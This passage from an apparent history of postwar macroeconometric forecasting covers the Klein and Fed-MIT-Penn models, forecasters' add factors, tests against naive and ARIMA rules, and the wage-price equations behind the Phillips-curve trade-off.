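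P. J. Verdoorn described repeated consultation with experts as the normal way to produce a forecast at the Dutch Central Planning Bureau. Experts gave their opinions on a provisional first solution, and the staff put these into the model along with any other relevant information. They repeated this process until the forecast was consistent with both the experts' views and the equations, and was therefore ready to publish.

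### The Fed-MIT-Penn model at the Federal Reserve

The Federal Reserve came late to forecasting. During the 1950s its staff followed the "Riefler rule", named after an influential adviser to the chairman, and neither made nor discussed forecasts. By the early 1960s members of Congress and academic economists were complaining that the Fed had no proper analysis behind its decisions. Daniel Brill, who became head of research at the Board of Governors, wanted a model that traced the effects of the Fed's own instruments, such as the discount rate and bank reserves, on spending.

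Modigliani and Ando joined the project for a different reason. They had been arguing with Milton Friedman and David Meiselman about whether the money supply or government spending had the more reliable effect on output. The exchange filled about a hundred pages of the *American Economic Review* in December 1965 but did not settle the question, partly because both sides relied on equations with only two variables. Modigliani and Ando hoped that a detailed model would give a clearer answer.

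De Leeuw and Edward Gramlich led the work at the Fed, where Enid Miller, Helen Popkin, Peter Tinsley and others worked on banks and financial markets. On the academic side, Charles Bischoff modelled investment in plant and equipment, de Menil modelled wages and the influence of unions, Dwight Jaffee studied credit rationing, and Larry Meyer was in charge of housing. Gordon Sparks wrote the equation for mortgage demand, and Robert Rasche played a key part in handling data and running simulations. Progress was uneven, and in December 1967 Ando complained that the colleague responsible for consumption had done no work on it.

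The two groups kept separate versions for several years. The Fed needed a working model quickly and had one by November 1967. The academics preferred to improve each equation first, and their version was not running until the summer of 1968. Brill also wanted to keep the Fed's modifications confidential, and worried that "strange results" from an untested model would be embarrassing if they became public. Backhouse and Cherrier date the merger to 1969, while Acosta (2019), in *Essays on the history of macroeconometric modeling*, dates it to 1968 and adds that several versions continued to exist. The team reported that it first had a single model in early 1970.

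When a simulation exploded or drifted away from the data, the cause could be anywhere in the model. The Fed's staff looked for it with "diagnostic simulations", in which they replaced the output of whole blocks with actual data. If simulated investment was wrong in the full model but accurate when the staff used actual interest rates, for instance, the error probably came from the financial block. The staff then revised equations to reduce the errors, as de Leeuw did with consumption. But according to Boumans and Duarte, the economist Robert Hall told an audience at MIT in 1971 that the equations in this model and the Brookings model looked good individually but gave nonsensical results together.

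By then the Fed had a routine for forecasting without a model. From June 1964 the staff prepared a "Greenbook" of economic projections for the Federal Open Market Committee, which sets monetary policy. Specialists in each sector made the projections using their own judgment. James Pierce, an econometrician on the staff, described their method this way: "You just stare at the wall and figure out what's going to happen." A "Bluebook" with alternative policies followed in 1965. When model forecasts became available in late 1967, the staff blended them with the specialists' projections. In 1968 Ando told the Board that the staff could do this by putting an expert's forecast of housing expenditure into the model and solving for everything else.

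William McChesney Martin, Fed chairman until 1970, encouraged this research but doubted that anyone could quantify the effects of monetary policy. His doubts grew after 1968, when President Johnson introduced a temporary income tax surcharge to curb inflation. The staff predicted a fall in spending, which suggested that the Fed could stop tightening, but spending did not fall. Martin later warned of a disease called "statisticalitis". The forecast error is hard to blame on the model alone or on the staff's judgment alone, because the staff had combined the two.

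Arthur Burns, the economist who succeeded him, had spent his career studying business cycles directly from the data, and he trusted his own reading of the figures more than any model. The Bluebook usually offered three options, and committee members were expected to choose the middle one, B. Pierce said that Burns told the staff beforehand what he wanted B to be, and that they then produced projections to match. Pierce was one of Burns's main antagonists inside the Fed, but another adviser, Peter Keir, remembered much the same thing. Even among the model's supporters, Ando was not optimistic about its short-run forecasts, and Pierce agreed that the specialists did better over short periods, although he thought the model was better at warning of a recession further ahead.

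The model therefore probably had little influence on monetary policy before 1973, and it is unlikely to have been a main cause of any mistakes the Fed made in those years.

### Did the adjustments help?

Haitovsky, Treyz and Su set out to measure how much the forecasters' adjustments contributed. Only Wharton and OBE had kept good enough records. For each forecast, the researchers recovered the version of the model in use, the guesses for the exogenous variables and every add factor. They then solved the model with the forecasters' add factors, with add factors set by a mechanical rule, and with none. They did this once with the guessed exogenous variables and once with the actual ones. The Wharton forecasts ran from the third quarter of 1966 to the third quarter of 1969, and the OBE forecasts began in the second quarter of 1967.

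The table gives the mean absolute error for nominal GNP in billions of dollars. US GNP was about $860 billion in 1968.

| Forecast | Exogenous variables | Forecasters' add factors | Mechanical rule | No add factors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wharton, one quarter ahead | Guessed | 3.8 | 9.6 | 28.7 |
| Wharton, one quarter ahead | Actual | 6.0 | 11.0 | 27.3 |
| Wharton, four quarters ahead | Guessed | 12.6 | 23.9 | 27.4 |
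| Wharton, four quarters ahead | Actual | 14.2 | 22.4 | 25.0 |
| OBE, one quarter ahead | Guessed | 2.1 | 4.7 | 6.3 |
| OBE, one quarter ahead | Actual | 4.4 | 4.6 | 6.4 |

Without add factors, the Wharton model was useless for forecasting the next quarter. Its equations for total wages had drifted from the actual figures, which produced an error of about $25 billion in disposable income. That error carried over into consumption and then output. A mechanical correction removed most of the error. The OBE model's equations had no large persistent errors, so add factors made less difference to its forecasts.

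The forecasters' own add factors also improved on the mechanical rule. For Wharton, the improvement was still large four quarters ahead, and early figures for the current quarter could hardly explain a gain at that distance.

Surprisingly, replacing the forecasters' guesses for the exogenous variables with the correct values made their forecasts worse. At OBE the error one quarter ahead doubled. The small model shows how this can happen. Suppose a forecaster guesses that investment and government spending will total 400, when the true figure is 410, and the model gives output of 1,500. From other information the forecaster expects 1,520, so he adds 10 to the consumption equation and publishes 1,520, which proves correct. If a researcher later puts in the correct 410 but keeps the add factor, the model gives 1,540, which is 20 too high because the add factor was already making up for the low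 guess.

Haitovsky and colleagues concluded that something like this had happened at both institutions, at least for the first quarter. This makes it harder to use ex post simulations to find out what went wrong in 1974. If forecasters had chosen their add factors to offset wrong assumptions, rerunning the model with the true oil price but the same add factors would not cleanly test the equations.

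The study covers two models over about three years without a recession, so its figures may not apply to less stable periods. Later evidence also favours adjustment, though less strongly. In 1990 McNees, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston, published a comparison of adjusted and mechanical forecasts from four prominent forecasters, each using a single model. Adjustment improved 62 percent of 841 one-quarter-ahead forecasts. It improved 90 percent of forecasts for short-term interest rates, for which forecasters already had current data, but only 55 percent for real GNP and 36 percent for imports. More than a quarter of all adjustments were in the wrong direction. Forecasters also tended to adjust too much, as a smaller change would have been better in 54 percent of cases.

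### What an adjusted forecast proves

Karl Brunner, a monetarist critic of the Fed, argued in 1973 that model-builders were confusing a "pragmatic" claim, that their model gave good forecasts, with a "cognitive" one, that its account of the economy was correct. He thought so much "pragmatic numerology" went into making the models fit that good forecasts were no evidence for the theory or for the policy advice based on it. Lucas agreed, and considered the need for constant correction a sign that the equations were misconceived. Robert Gordon wrote in 1972 that repeated alterations had left the Brookings model "almost devoid of theory", though he had a better opinion of the Wharton and Fed-MIT-Penn models.

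Brunner's argument is easy to check in the small model. With an add factor a in the consumption equation, the solution for output is

Y = 700 + 2(I + G) + 2a

The forecaster can choose the add factor a to produce any value of Y, and the multiplier stays at 2. Another forecaster whose model has a multiplier of 1.5 can choose a different add factor and publish the same forecast. If the forecast is correct, it supports both models equally, even though 10 more of government spending raises output by 20 in the first model and by 15 in the second.

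The builders mostly defended adjustment on other grounds. Gramlich said in 1969 that using a model for the main economic relationships could free forecasters to concentrate on special developments. Behravesh pointed out that someone who forecasts by judgment alone also has a model of the economy in mind, but rarely publishes it, so nobody can find its weak points. With an econometric model, an adjustment to one equation also changes income, imports, employment and the other variables consistently, which would be very hard to do by judgment for several hundred variables.

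Haitovsky and colleagues went further and argued that the fairest test of a model used the forecasters' add factors and the actual exogenous variables, because past data cannot reliably show the effects of unusual events. On this test Wharton's one-quarter error was $6.0 billion, against $11.0 billion with the mechanical rule. This is good evidence that the add factors contained information about the economy and did more than cancel out bad guesses about the exogenous variables. It also supports Brunner's point, since the information came from the forecasters.

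Whether those forecasters would have done as well without a model is harder to say, because nobody recorded the same person's forecasts with and without one. Wharton and OBE generally did better than three groups of forecasters who relied on judgment, but these were different people. (Some very simple statistical benchmarks did as well as either model, or better.)

A fair test of the theory would have needed to exclude adjustment. In July 1967 Allan Meltzer, Brunner's collaborator, proposed such a test to Modigliani, in which each side would estimate its equation on data up to the end of 1961 and then predict changes in short-term interest rates from 1962 to 1966. Rasche, replying for Modigliani, accepted three of Meltzer's four proposed tests. Backhouse and Cherrier could not establish whether anyone carried them out.

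### Selling forecasts

Businesses cared much less about this dispute. The University of Pennsylvania set up Wharton Econometric Forecasting Associates in 1969 as a non-profit organisation to run the Wharton model, and it took over maintaining and distributing the Fed-MIT-Penn model after the Fed's contract with the academics ended in 1970. Michael Evans, a colleague of Klein's, founded Chase Econometrics, which competed with Eckstein's DRI. Both companies soon made money. According to the *Harvard Crimson*, DRI was worth over $100 million to the publisher McGraw-Hill, which bought it in 1979.

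By 1975 some models regularly gave subscribers forecasts for as many as 400 variables, so a manufacturer could look up the parts of the economy that affected its own sales. Subscribers could also see how the forecast changed under different assumptions about taxes or the money supply. These alternative forecasts were easy to produce once the model was running.

Customers were also paying for the add factors. Kling, a former member of the Fed's staff, wrote that the large commercial models contained hundreds of them, and that the judgment of people such as Eckstein and Evans mattered more to most customers than the models did. Backhouse and Cherrier agree that customers saw the adjustments as a sign of flexibility, since a forecaster could account for a recent change in business conditions long before the model was next re-estimated.

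This arrangement worked best when equations drifted slowly. Firms re-estimated their models every three to five years, so a forecast made in 1974 could easily use coefficients from a period of much lower inflation. After the 1973 oil crisis, the models repeatedly predicted too little inflation. Forecasters had to make larger and more frequent adjustments, and they had very little experience of such conditions to help them judge how large the adjustments should be.

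## The forecasting and policy record before 1973

By 1973 the model-builders had a good reputation, much of it based on a few episodes. Admirers credited Klein with rejecting most economists' prediction of a slump after the Second World War, and with forecasting a mild recession after the Korean War. In 1964 the US government followed Keynesian advice and cut taxes, and the economy then grew much as the advisers had hoped. Economists also measured the errors of published forecasts and compared the models with simple statistical rules. Their findings are less famous and less flattering than these episodes, but far from a record of failure.

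### The slump that did not come

In 1945 it was reasonable to expect mass unemployment. The government was about to stop buying weapons, about 8.5 million servicemen were coming home, and the last peacetime decade had been the Depression. Pinzón-Fuchs notes that Klein's teacher, Paul Samuelson, had published an article titled "Unemployment Ahead" in September 1944.

Everett Hagen, an official in the agency that managed the return to a peacetime economy, prepared two influential forecasts just after Japan's surrender. According to the Cato Institute's *New Deal Recovery Part 21*, the more favourable one underestimated 1946 GNP by about 12 percent and the other by more than 15.5 percent. Because Hagen overestimated government spending, he must have underestimated private spending by even more. Private economists did no better. The worst projections were of 20 million or more people out of work,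 according to a 1947 article by the economist W. S. Woytinsky, quoted by Cafe Hayek (2012).

Most of these forecasts came from a calculation much like the two-equation toy model at the start of this account. Haavelmo, then in Washington, wrote that the experts used a simple relation between consumption and income and guessed the volume of investment. Cochrane (2012), in *Negative stimulus 1946*, quotes Klein's own post-mortem of that year, which calls this the "simplest Keynesian" model. The first well-known failure of Keynesian forecasting therefore came almost thirty years before the oil shocks.

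Late in 1945, Klein did a trial run of an early version of his 16-equation model. Albert Hart, an economist working on a report about post-war strategy, had asked him whether the model would confirm the expected 8 to 10 million unemployed. According to Hart's later account, which Bjerkholt reproduces, Klein leaned towards the pessimists and warned that data from depressed years might bias the model towards predicting another depression. A few days later he came back surprised that the calculation pointed to strong inflationary pressure and almost no increase in unemployment.

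He was right about both. Unemployment stayed between 3 and 5 percent from 1946 to 1948, according to The Money Illusion's *1946*, and prices rose fast. Output fell 20.6 percent in 1946 as war production ended, on the official figures that the Independent Institute cites, but mass unemployment did not return.

The forecast deserves less credit than Klein's obituaries gave it. He never published it, because the model was unfinished and much of the data consisted of unreliable preliminary estimates. Hart wrote up the calculations three decades later and sent them to *Econometrica*, which rejected the paper. Without the calculations, nobody can check which equations or assumptions produced the result.

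A later test makes luck a more likely explanation. Andrew Marshall, a colleague at the Cowles Commission, put the actual figures for 1946 and 1947 into the finished version of the model, whose coefficients came from pre-war data. Christ reports that the consumption equation predicted about 15 percent too little in 1946 and 16 percent too little in 1947. The output equation was too high by $61 billion and $38 billion in those years, measured in 1934 prices. For comparison, private output in 1948 was only about $90 billion. Marshall's results led to the rejection of three of the twelve estimated equations and cast doubt on two more.

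Christ thought the consumption equation had probably left out money. After years of rationing and high wartime pay, the country held about twice as much money, adjusted for prices, as at any time between 1921 and 1939. Klein's equation contained only income and a time trend, so it could not represent households spending their wartime savings, the pent-up demand that is the usual explanation of the boom. The early version Klein ran in 1945 may have differed from the one Marshall tested, but it is hard to argue that the model's forecast was correct for the right reason.

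Forecasters who relied on judgment went on expecting a slump. Zarnowitz (1992), in *An Analysis of Annual and Multiperiod Quarterly Aggregate Forecasts*, describes one reputable private group that on average predicted a 6 percent fall in nominal GNP for 1947, when GNP actually rose by about 11 percent. The group predicted a slight fall for 1948 as well, but GNP rose almost as fast as it had in 1947.

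### A mild recession after Korea

The Korean armistice of July 1953 raised the same question on a smaller scale, since defence spending was about to fall again. Colin Clark, a British economist known for his early work on national income, warned in the *Manchester Guardian* of a severe American depression. Klein and Goldberger replied with a forecast from their new model of only a mild recession in 1954, and the recession was short and mild.

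Unlike the trial run of 1945, this was an ex ante forecast, and the forecasters published it. It was also more accurate than Clark's, but few American forecasters shared his view. Zarnowitz (1972), in *Forecasting Economic Conditions*, points out that the downturn had begun in about July 1953, so anyone forecasting 1954 in November or December could already see it. Most expected it to be short and mild. The forecasters in Zarnowitz's later collection, most of whom used no formal model, also predicted a fall in GNP for 1954, but overestimated its size.

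Klein and Goldberger therefore showed that a model could produce a sensible forecast when a well-known economist was badly wrong. To show that it added something to ordinary business judgment, they would have needed a case in which the model disagreed with that judgment and was right.

### The tax cut of 1964

President Kennedy proposed a large cut in income taxes in January 1963, when unemployment was nearly 6 percent. Congress passed it in February 1964, after his death. Once fully in force, it reduced taxes by more than $11 billion a year, mostly for households, at a time when GNP was a little over $600 billion. The federal budget was already in deficit, so the cut was a deliberate attempt to raise private spending by leaving people with more money.

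Kennedy's Council of Economic Advisers, under Walter Heller, set out the expected effects of the tax cut in its January 1963 report. American consumers had for years spent 92 to 94 percent of their after-tax income, so the Council expected them to spend most of the tax cut, and that spending would become income for others. The Council put the multiplier on this extra consumption at about 2 and expected business investment to add more. The calculation used a consumption relation and a multiplier and did not require solving a large model. The SSRC model was not yet ready for such work.

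In January 1964 the Council forecast GNP of about $623 billion for the year, assuming the tax cut would pass. The first official estimate was within about $1 billion of that. For 1965 the Council forecast about $660 billion, and actual GNP was about $676 billion. Unemployment fell from about 5.5 percent in early 1964 to 4 percent at the end of 1965.

Arthur Okun, a member of the Council, then estimated how much of the growth came from the tax cut. In *Measuring the Impact of the 1964 Tax Reduction*, written in 1965 and published in 1968, he put the contribution to GNP at $25 billion by the middle of 1965 and $36 billion in the long run. Nobody can observe what GNP would have been without the tax cut, so Okun calculated it using equations for consumption and investment. These equations already assumed that people spend most of any increase in after-tax income, and his estimate would be wrong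 if they did not. Later accounts nevertheless often treat his figures as proof that the prediction came true.

The small model used in earlier sections illustrates the difficulty. In it, households spend half of each extra dollar of after-tax income in the first period. With past consumption unchanged, a tax cut of 10 therefore raises output by 10 in that period. If output actually rises by 15, an economist using this model attributes 10 to the tax cut and 5 to other causes. An economist using a different spending coefficient would divide the same rise of 15 differently.

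Other causes certainly contributed to the expansion. The Federal Reserve let money and credit grow along with the economy, so monetarists such as Friedman could attribute much of the growth to money. Spending on the Vietnam War also rose quickly from the second half of 1965. Hendry's judgment that modellers had predicted the effects of the stimulus well is therefore fair for the direction and rough size of the growth that followed, but harder to defend as a claim about the multiplier. Full macroeconometric models also contributed little to the prediction.

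### The surcharge of 1968

By 1967 the problem was inflation, and the Council wanted to use the same method in reverse. In June 1968 Congress passed a temporary 10 percent surcharge on income tax bills and limited federal spending. Most forecasters expected a marked slowdown. Some officials feared the government had done too much, and in August the Federal Reserve lowered its discount rate slightly.

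Households paid much of the surcharge by saving less. Consumption stayed strong in the second half of 1968, and the economy slowed less than expected. Consumer price inflation rose from under 5 percent during 1968 to about 6 percent during 1969.

The economist Robert Eisner argued in *Fiscal and Monetary Policy Reconsidered* (1969) that a good theory of consumption would have predicted this. If households plan their spending over many years, a tax due to expire in twelve months hardly changes what they can afford. Modigliani's lifetime theory of consumption had the same implication. Yet the consumption equations in general use contained after-tax income, so a dollar lost to a temporary tax lowered predicted spending as much as a dollar lost to a permanent one.

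In the small model, a tax increase of 10 lowers consumption by 5 before any multiplier effect, and output by 10 in the first period. If households regard the tax as temporary and cut their spending by just 1, output falls by only 2.

Okun defended the forecasts in *The Personal Tax Surcharge and Consumer Demand, 1968–70* (1971), using consumption equations from several large models. He found that spending on most goods and services was closer to what the equations implied with the surcharge than without it. The main exception was car sales, which were much stronger than expected. This is a reasonable defence against the claim that the surcharge had no effect, but it relies on the kind of equation that was in dispute. The Fed's easier policy and strong demand for housing also made the effect of the tax change harder to isolate, as easy money had in 1964.

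The good forecast of 1964 can't be counted as evidence for the standard multiplier without counting the bad forecast of 1968 against it. A more consistent reading is that people responded more to a tax change they expected to last. If so, the coefficient on after-tax income depended on how people understood the policy, but economists had treated it as fixed when advising governments.

### Cycles from random numbers

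In *The Dynamic Properties of the Klein-Goldberger Model* (1959), Irma and Frank Adelman tested whether the model could generate business cycles by itself, not whether its individual forecasts were accurate. They extended the exogenous variables along smooth trends and used a computer to simulate a hundred years. The model produced steady growth with no cycles, and after one large shock it soon returned to its growth path.

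When the Adelmans then added random disturbances to the exogenous variables alone, the cycles were too small. For their main experiment, they added a random error to each behavioural equation in every year, about as large as that equation's errors in the past data. Output then rose and fell in cycles of about four years, with swings of realistic size. Variables that usually turned early or late in actual American cycles mostly did so in the simulated ones too.

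A similar effect appears in the small model if households spend 10 more or 10 less than usual each period, depending on a coin toss. Each toss moves output by 20 in the same period, and 60 percent of output's deviation from normal carries over to the next period. If the tosses come up heads, heads, tails, heads, tails, tails, tails, heads, output is 20 above normal, 32 above, 1 below, 20 above, 8 below, 25 below, 35 below and 1 below. This looks like a boom followed by a slump, although each toss is independent of the others.

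The Norwegian economist Ragnar Frisch and Eugen Slutsky, a statistician working in Moscow, had proposed this explanation of business cycles around 1930. The Adelmans showed that a model estimated for an actual economy behaved as the theory predicted. This was a demanding test because nobody had designed the equations to produce four-year cycles. But many other systems that carry shocks forward would also produce cycles, so the result could not show that the Klein–Goldberger equations were correct.

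If random shocks cause recessions, even a forecaster with a perfect model can predict only how the effects of past shocks will fade, and a new recession will usually come as a surprise.

### How accurate were the annual forecasts?

Victor Zarnowitz of the University of Chicago and the National Bureau of Economic Research collected published forecasts and compared them with the first official figures. He included forecasts from the Michigan and Wharton models, the Council of Economic Advisers, surveys of forecasters, and groups of business economists who relied mainly on judgment. Most forecasters published their figures late in the year for the year ahead.

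His main benchmark was a naive forecast that next year's growth will equal this year's. The table gives the mean absolute error (the average size of the errors, regardless of sign) in percentage points of annual growth. The nominal GNP figures come from the study cited above, and the real GNP and price figures come from an earlier version, Zarnowitz (1978), *On the Accuracy and Properties of Recent Macroeconomic Forecasts*.

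| Variable and years | Selected private forecasters | Michigan model | Wharton model | Naive forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal GNP, 1956–63 | 1.4 | – | – | 3.4 |
| Nominal GNP, 1963–76 | 0.9 | 1.3 | 0.8 | 2.3 |
| Real GNP, 1959–67 | 1.3 | 1.0 | – | 2.7 |
| Price level, 1959–67 | 0.6 | 0.7 | – | 0.3 |

Forecasts of nominal GNP were good. From the early 1960s, most had an average error of about one percentage point, when GNP was growing by about 8 percent a year, and the average error across all the groups was less than half that of the naive forecast. The period 1963–76 includes the first oil shock, but errors in output and prices can offset each other, so much of the damage to forecast accuracy doesn't show up in nominal GNP.

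The comparison depends on the benchmark. Nominal growth varied so much in the 1950s that repeating last year's figure was a poor method. Projecting the average growth of the previous four years worked nearly as well as the experts' forecasts in 1956–63, when the experts' errors were 84 percent as large as that rule's. In 1963–76 they were 56 percent as large. Zarnowitz attributes more than a third of the average error in annual GNP forecasts to the preliminary figures that forecasters had to start from.

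Forecasts of real growth also easily beat the naive rule, but their average error was larger relative to actual growth. From 1953 to 1968, the Michigan forecasts for real GNP missed by about 1.5 points on average, when the average change was 3.8 points. Business economists did about as well.

The largest errors came in recessions. Real GNP fell in 1954, 1958, 1970 and 1974, and Zarnowitz found ten forecasts for those years, eight of which had predicted growth. When forecasters missed a turning point, their average error was 2.85 points, compared with about 1 point in other cases.

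The difficulty is clearer in quarterly forecasts by business economists, which missed 39 of 43 declines in GNP. Of the 19 declines they predicted, only 4 took place. Zarnowitz concluded that forecasters could recognise a downturn fairly promptly once it had begun, but had little ability to predict one well in advance. This is what one would expect from the Adelmans' result.

Inflation forecasts were the weakest part of the record. From 1959 to 1967 inflation averaged about 2 percent a year and changed slowly, so a forecast of no change was hard to beat. The forecasters' errors were about twice as large as those of this naive forecast. They also relied heavily on the last known inflation rate. Over 1959–76, the previous year's inflation accounts for about three-quarters of the variation in the Michigan model's inflation forecasts. Such forecasts work while inflation is steady but lag about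 a year behind when it speeds up.

All these figures include the forecasters' judgment. The Michigan forecasts, for instance, came from a series of models that the staff revised almost every year and adjusted by hand.

### Contests with simple rules

To test a model's equations, economists had to remove the forecasters' judgment from its predictions. Christ made the first careful attempt in 1951. He revised Klein's model after Marshall's test, estimated it on data up to 1947, and used it to predict thirteen variables for 1948. He compared the results with predictions from two naive rules, which Marshall had used and Milton Friedman had also suggested. Under one rule, each variable would keep last year's value, and under the other, it would change by as much as it had the year before.

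Each rule beat the model on seven of the thirteen variables. When Christ estimated the predictions with a method that took more account of the model's theory, the model did even worse, and the no-change rule was more accurate in 15 of 21 comparisons. A single year is weak evidence, and 1948 was still close to the war. But most of the individual equations fitted 1948 about as well as they had fitted the past, even though together they produced mediocre forecasts.

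Christ did not think this made the model useless, because it might be able to predict the effect of a tax increase, which a rule that repeats last year's figure cannot do. Model-builders gave this reply for the next twenty years. They were right about the limits of naive rules, but they still needed evidence that a model's predictions about taxes were correct, and good forecasts would have provided some.

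The next tests used a stronger benchmark, the autoregression, which predicts a variable from its own past values, with weights estimated from the data. It contains no economics, but it can capture momentum and gradual returns to normal. In *The Predictive Performance of Quarterly Econometric Models of the United States*, Ronald Cooper (1972) compared seven quarterly models with autoregressions. The seven included the Wharton and OBE models, one by Klein and one by Liu, the critic of identification. Cooper's minimum standard was that a model should forecast better than a mechanical scheme with no economic information.

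To compare the models fairly, Cooper re-estimated each one on the same data, from 1949 to 1960, and used it to predict one quarter ahead from 1961 to 1965. He used the actual values of the exogenous variables, which gave the models information that no forecaster would have had. No model was best overall, and the autoregressions were more accurate than any of them for a large share of the variables.

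Charles Nelson reached a similar result for the Fed-MIT-Penn model in *The Prediction Performance of the FRB-MIT-PENN Model of the U.S. Economy* (1972). He compared its one-quarter-ahead predictions of fourteen variables with those of ARIMA models, which extend autoregressions by also using past forecast errors. The large model generally fitted better in the years used for estimation. From the beginning of 1967 to early 1969, after the estimation period, the ARIMA forecasts were more accurate for most variables, as critics of the modellers' specification searches had warned could happen.

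Nelson also combined the two forecasts. The best combinations usually gave some weight to each, so the large model left out useful information in the recent history of the variables it was supposed to explain. Its builders could have corrected this without giving up the theory behind it.

Philip Howrey, Klein and Michael McCarthy answered the tests in *Notes on Testing the Predictive Performance of Econometric Models* (1974). They objected that Cooper had re-estimated other people's models by a standard procedure. They argued that a model builder limited to data for 1949–60 would have chosen different equations rather than keep a specification designed for another period. They also thought that forecasting one quarter ahead was the wrong test, because momentum dominates over so short a period, while a model's account of how spending, income and prices affect each other matters more over a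 year or two. In addition, everyone who sold forecasts made adjustments to their models.

The argument about the forecast period has some support. In mechanical runs, the Wharton and OBE models often forecast worse than the simplest naive rules one or two quarters ahead, but compared better at three to six quarters. Zarnowitz still found none of the results really satisfactory, because naive rules are an easy standard over the longer periods. The objection to Cooper's re-estimation of the seven models is fair, but it implies that their equations needed a skilled person to rework them whenever the data changed. Nelson's test is harder to dismiss because the Fed-MIT-Penn team had chosen its own equations.

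Published forecasts did better in such tests. Zarnowitz cites three comparisons from 1974 to 1978 in which quarterly forecasts were on average more accurate than ARIMA models. Those forecasts included add factors and early information about the current quarter. Both kinds of test would be consistent with the equations alone being about as accurate as a statistical rule over short periods, and the people using them having improved the forecasts.

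Using the correct values of the exogenous variables made the Wharton and OBE forecasts worse, which Haitovsky and colleagues attributed largely to add factors. Zarnowitz was more convinced by an earlier analysis, in which Evans, Haitovsky and Treyz argued that forecasters had guessed government spending too low and the models' fiscal multipliers were too high, so the two errors cancelled. If so, the models could forecast GNP well and still exaggerate the effect of a change in the budget.

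### The position in 1973

The model-based forecasts that companies bought in the late 1960s were usually more accurate for the coming year than a projection of last year's growth, and their figures for consumption, investment and employment were consistent with each other. But there was no good evidence that a model gave a better forecast than an experienced economist without one, or that it could warn of a recession far in advance.

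Much of the accuracy also came from calm conditions, which made the economy unusually easy to forecast in the years when governments and companies came to trust the models. In one long series of forecasts that Zarnowitz examined, the errors for real GNP were much smaller in 1961–68 than in 1953–60, but returned to about their earlier size in 1969–76.

Forecasts had shown signs of trouble before the price of oil rose. From 1969 to 1971 forecasters typically predicted too much real growth and too little inflation, because they expected a slowing economy to bring inflation down quickly. The two errors partly offset each other, so forecasts of nominal GNP, the figure most people looked at, still seemed respectable. Forecasters made the same errors in 1973 and 1974.

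## How the models determined wages and prices

Forecasters in 1970 and 1971 relied on a part of the models known as the wage-price block when they expected a slowing economy to bring inflation down quickly. The block consisted mainly of two equations, one for how fast wages rose and one that explained prices from wages. It took unemployment and output from the rest of the model and supplied the prices needed to convert real quantities into dollars.

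### Markup pricing

In the wage equation, pay rises faster when unemployment is low, because employers who cannot find enough workers offer higher pay. Pay also rises faster after high inflation, because workers want to recover their lost purchasing power and employers who have raised their own prices can afford to pay more.

In the price equation, firms charge a markup over unit labour cost, which is the amount they pay in wages per unit of output. Suppose a worker earns $3 an hour, about the American average in 1969, and produces three units an hour. Unit labour cost is then $1, and a firm with a 40 percent markup charges $1.40. If the wage rises by 5 percent and output per hour by 3 percent, both unit labour cost and the price rise by about 2 percent. As long as the markup stays the same, inflation is roughly wage growth minus productivity growth.

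Most of the major American models shared these two equations, according to Klein's *Econometrics of Inflation, 1965–1974* (1977). The models allowed for demand, since firms may raise their markup when business is good, but they measured it in different ways. Some used capacity utilisation (how fully factories are working), and others used order backlogs or inventories.

Demand often had only a small direct effect on prices. In one Wharton equation for durable manufactures such as cars and machinery, when factories ran 5 percent above their average rate of the previous three years, prices rose by 0.4 percent relative to labour cost in the first quarter, and by about 1.3 percent after a year if the gap lasted. Wachter (1976), in *The Changing Cyclical Responsiveness of Wage Inflation*, noted that prices in estimated equations almost always followed costs rather than demand. A recession could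 therefore reduce inflation in these models mainly by slowing wage growth.

A model usually explained one main price in this way and tied the prices of consumer goods, machinery and exports to it. Import prices were generally determined outside the model.

### The trade-off

A small example shows what happens when the two equations are combined. Let W be the yearly growth of wages, P inflation and U the unemployment rate, all in percent, and suppose that productivity grows by 3 percent a year:

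W(t) = 3 + 0.5 × [5.5 − U(t)] + 0.5P(t−1)

P(t) = W(t) − 3

Putting the wage equation into the price equation gives

P(t) = 0.5 × [5.5 − U(t)] + 0.5P(t−1)

This is a Phillips curve, in which inflation is higher when unemployment is lower. If prices are stable and the government then spends enough to hold unemployment at 3.5 percent, two points below 5.5, inflation is 1 percent in the first year. In the second year, low unemployment again adds 1 point and the previous year's inflation adds half a point, so inflation is 1.5 percent. It eventually settles at 2 percent, because 2 = 1 + 0.5 × 2. The government can keep unemployment at 3.5 percent forever if it accepts 2 percent inflation.

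If c is the coefficient on past inflation, inflation settles at

P = 0.5 × (5.5 − U) ÷ (1 − c)

With c at 0.9, unemployment of 3.5 percent eventually leads to stable inflation of 10 percent, a much worse trade-off. With c at 1, the formula would divide by zero. Inflation then rises by another percentage point every year that unemployment stays at 3.5 percent, and holds steady only at 5.5 percent unemployment.

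| Year with unemployment at 3.5 percent | Inflation if c = 0.5 | Inflation if c = 0.9 | Inflation if c = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 1.9 | 2.0 |
| 3 | 1.8 | 2.7 | 3.0 |
| 5 | 1.9 | 4.1 | 5.0 |
| 10 | 2.0 | 6.5 | 10.0 |
| In the end | 2.0 | 10.0 | no limit |

Any value of c below one therefore implies a lasting trade-off between inflation and unemployment. Over the first two years, the three columns differ by at most half a point, so a forecaster who started from stable prices would hardly have noticed a wrong value of c.

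The value of c matters much more once inflation is high. If inflation is 5 percent and unemployment is 5.5 percent, inflation halves within a year when c is 0.5 but stays at 5 percent when c is 1. Someone using 0.5 would expect inflation to fade without much of a recession, which is close to what forecasters expected in 1970.

### From Klein–Goldberger to Fed-MIT-Penn

Lucas, in *Econometric Policy Evaluation*, found the trade-off between inflation and unemployment in the 1955 version of the Klein–Goldberger model, the earliest case he knew of. Economists usually trace it to A. W. Phillips, who published a study of British wages and unemployment in 1958, and to Paul Samuelson and Robert Solow, who applied the idea to the United States two years later. Lucas thought these three had mainly made it central to policy debates. He also thought the model's wage-price block had survived "with minimal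 conceptual change" in every forecasting model of the early 1970s.

The Fed-MIT-Penn model had no wage-price block until some time after the simulations of December 1967. A few years later, de Menil, from the academic team, and Jared Enzler of the Federal Reserve were using the model to draw a long-run Phillips curve. Economists produced such a curve by running a model under a range of hypothetical policies and plotting the average inflation and unemployment that resulted from each, so officials could read it as a list of combinations to choose from.

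The trade-off between inflation and unemployment followed from the models' estimated coefficients and did not have to be assumed directly. Lucas complained that it was not based on a theory of the economy as a whole. He wrote that economists had long known that wages and prices rise faster in booms, but the inference that permanent inflation would bring a permanent boom had gone "from obvious fallacy to cornerstone of the theory of economic policy".

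### The natural-rate argument

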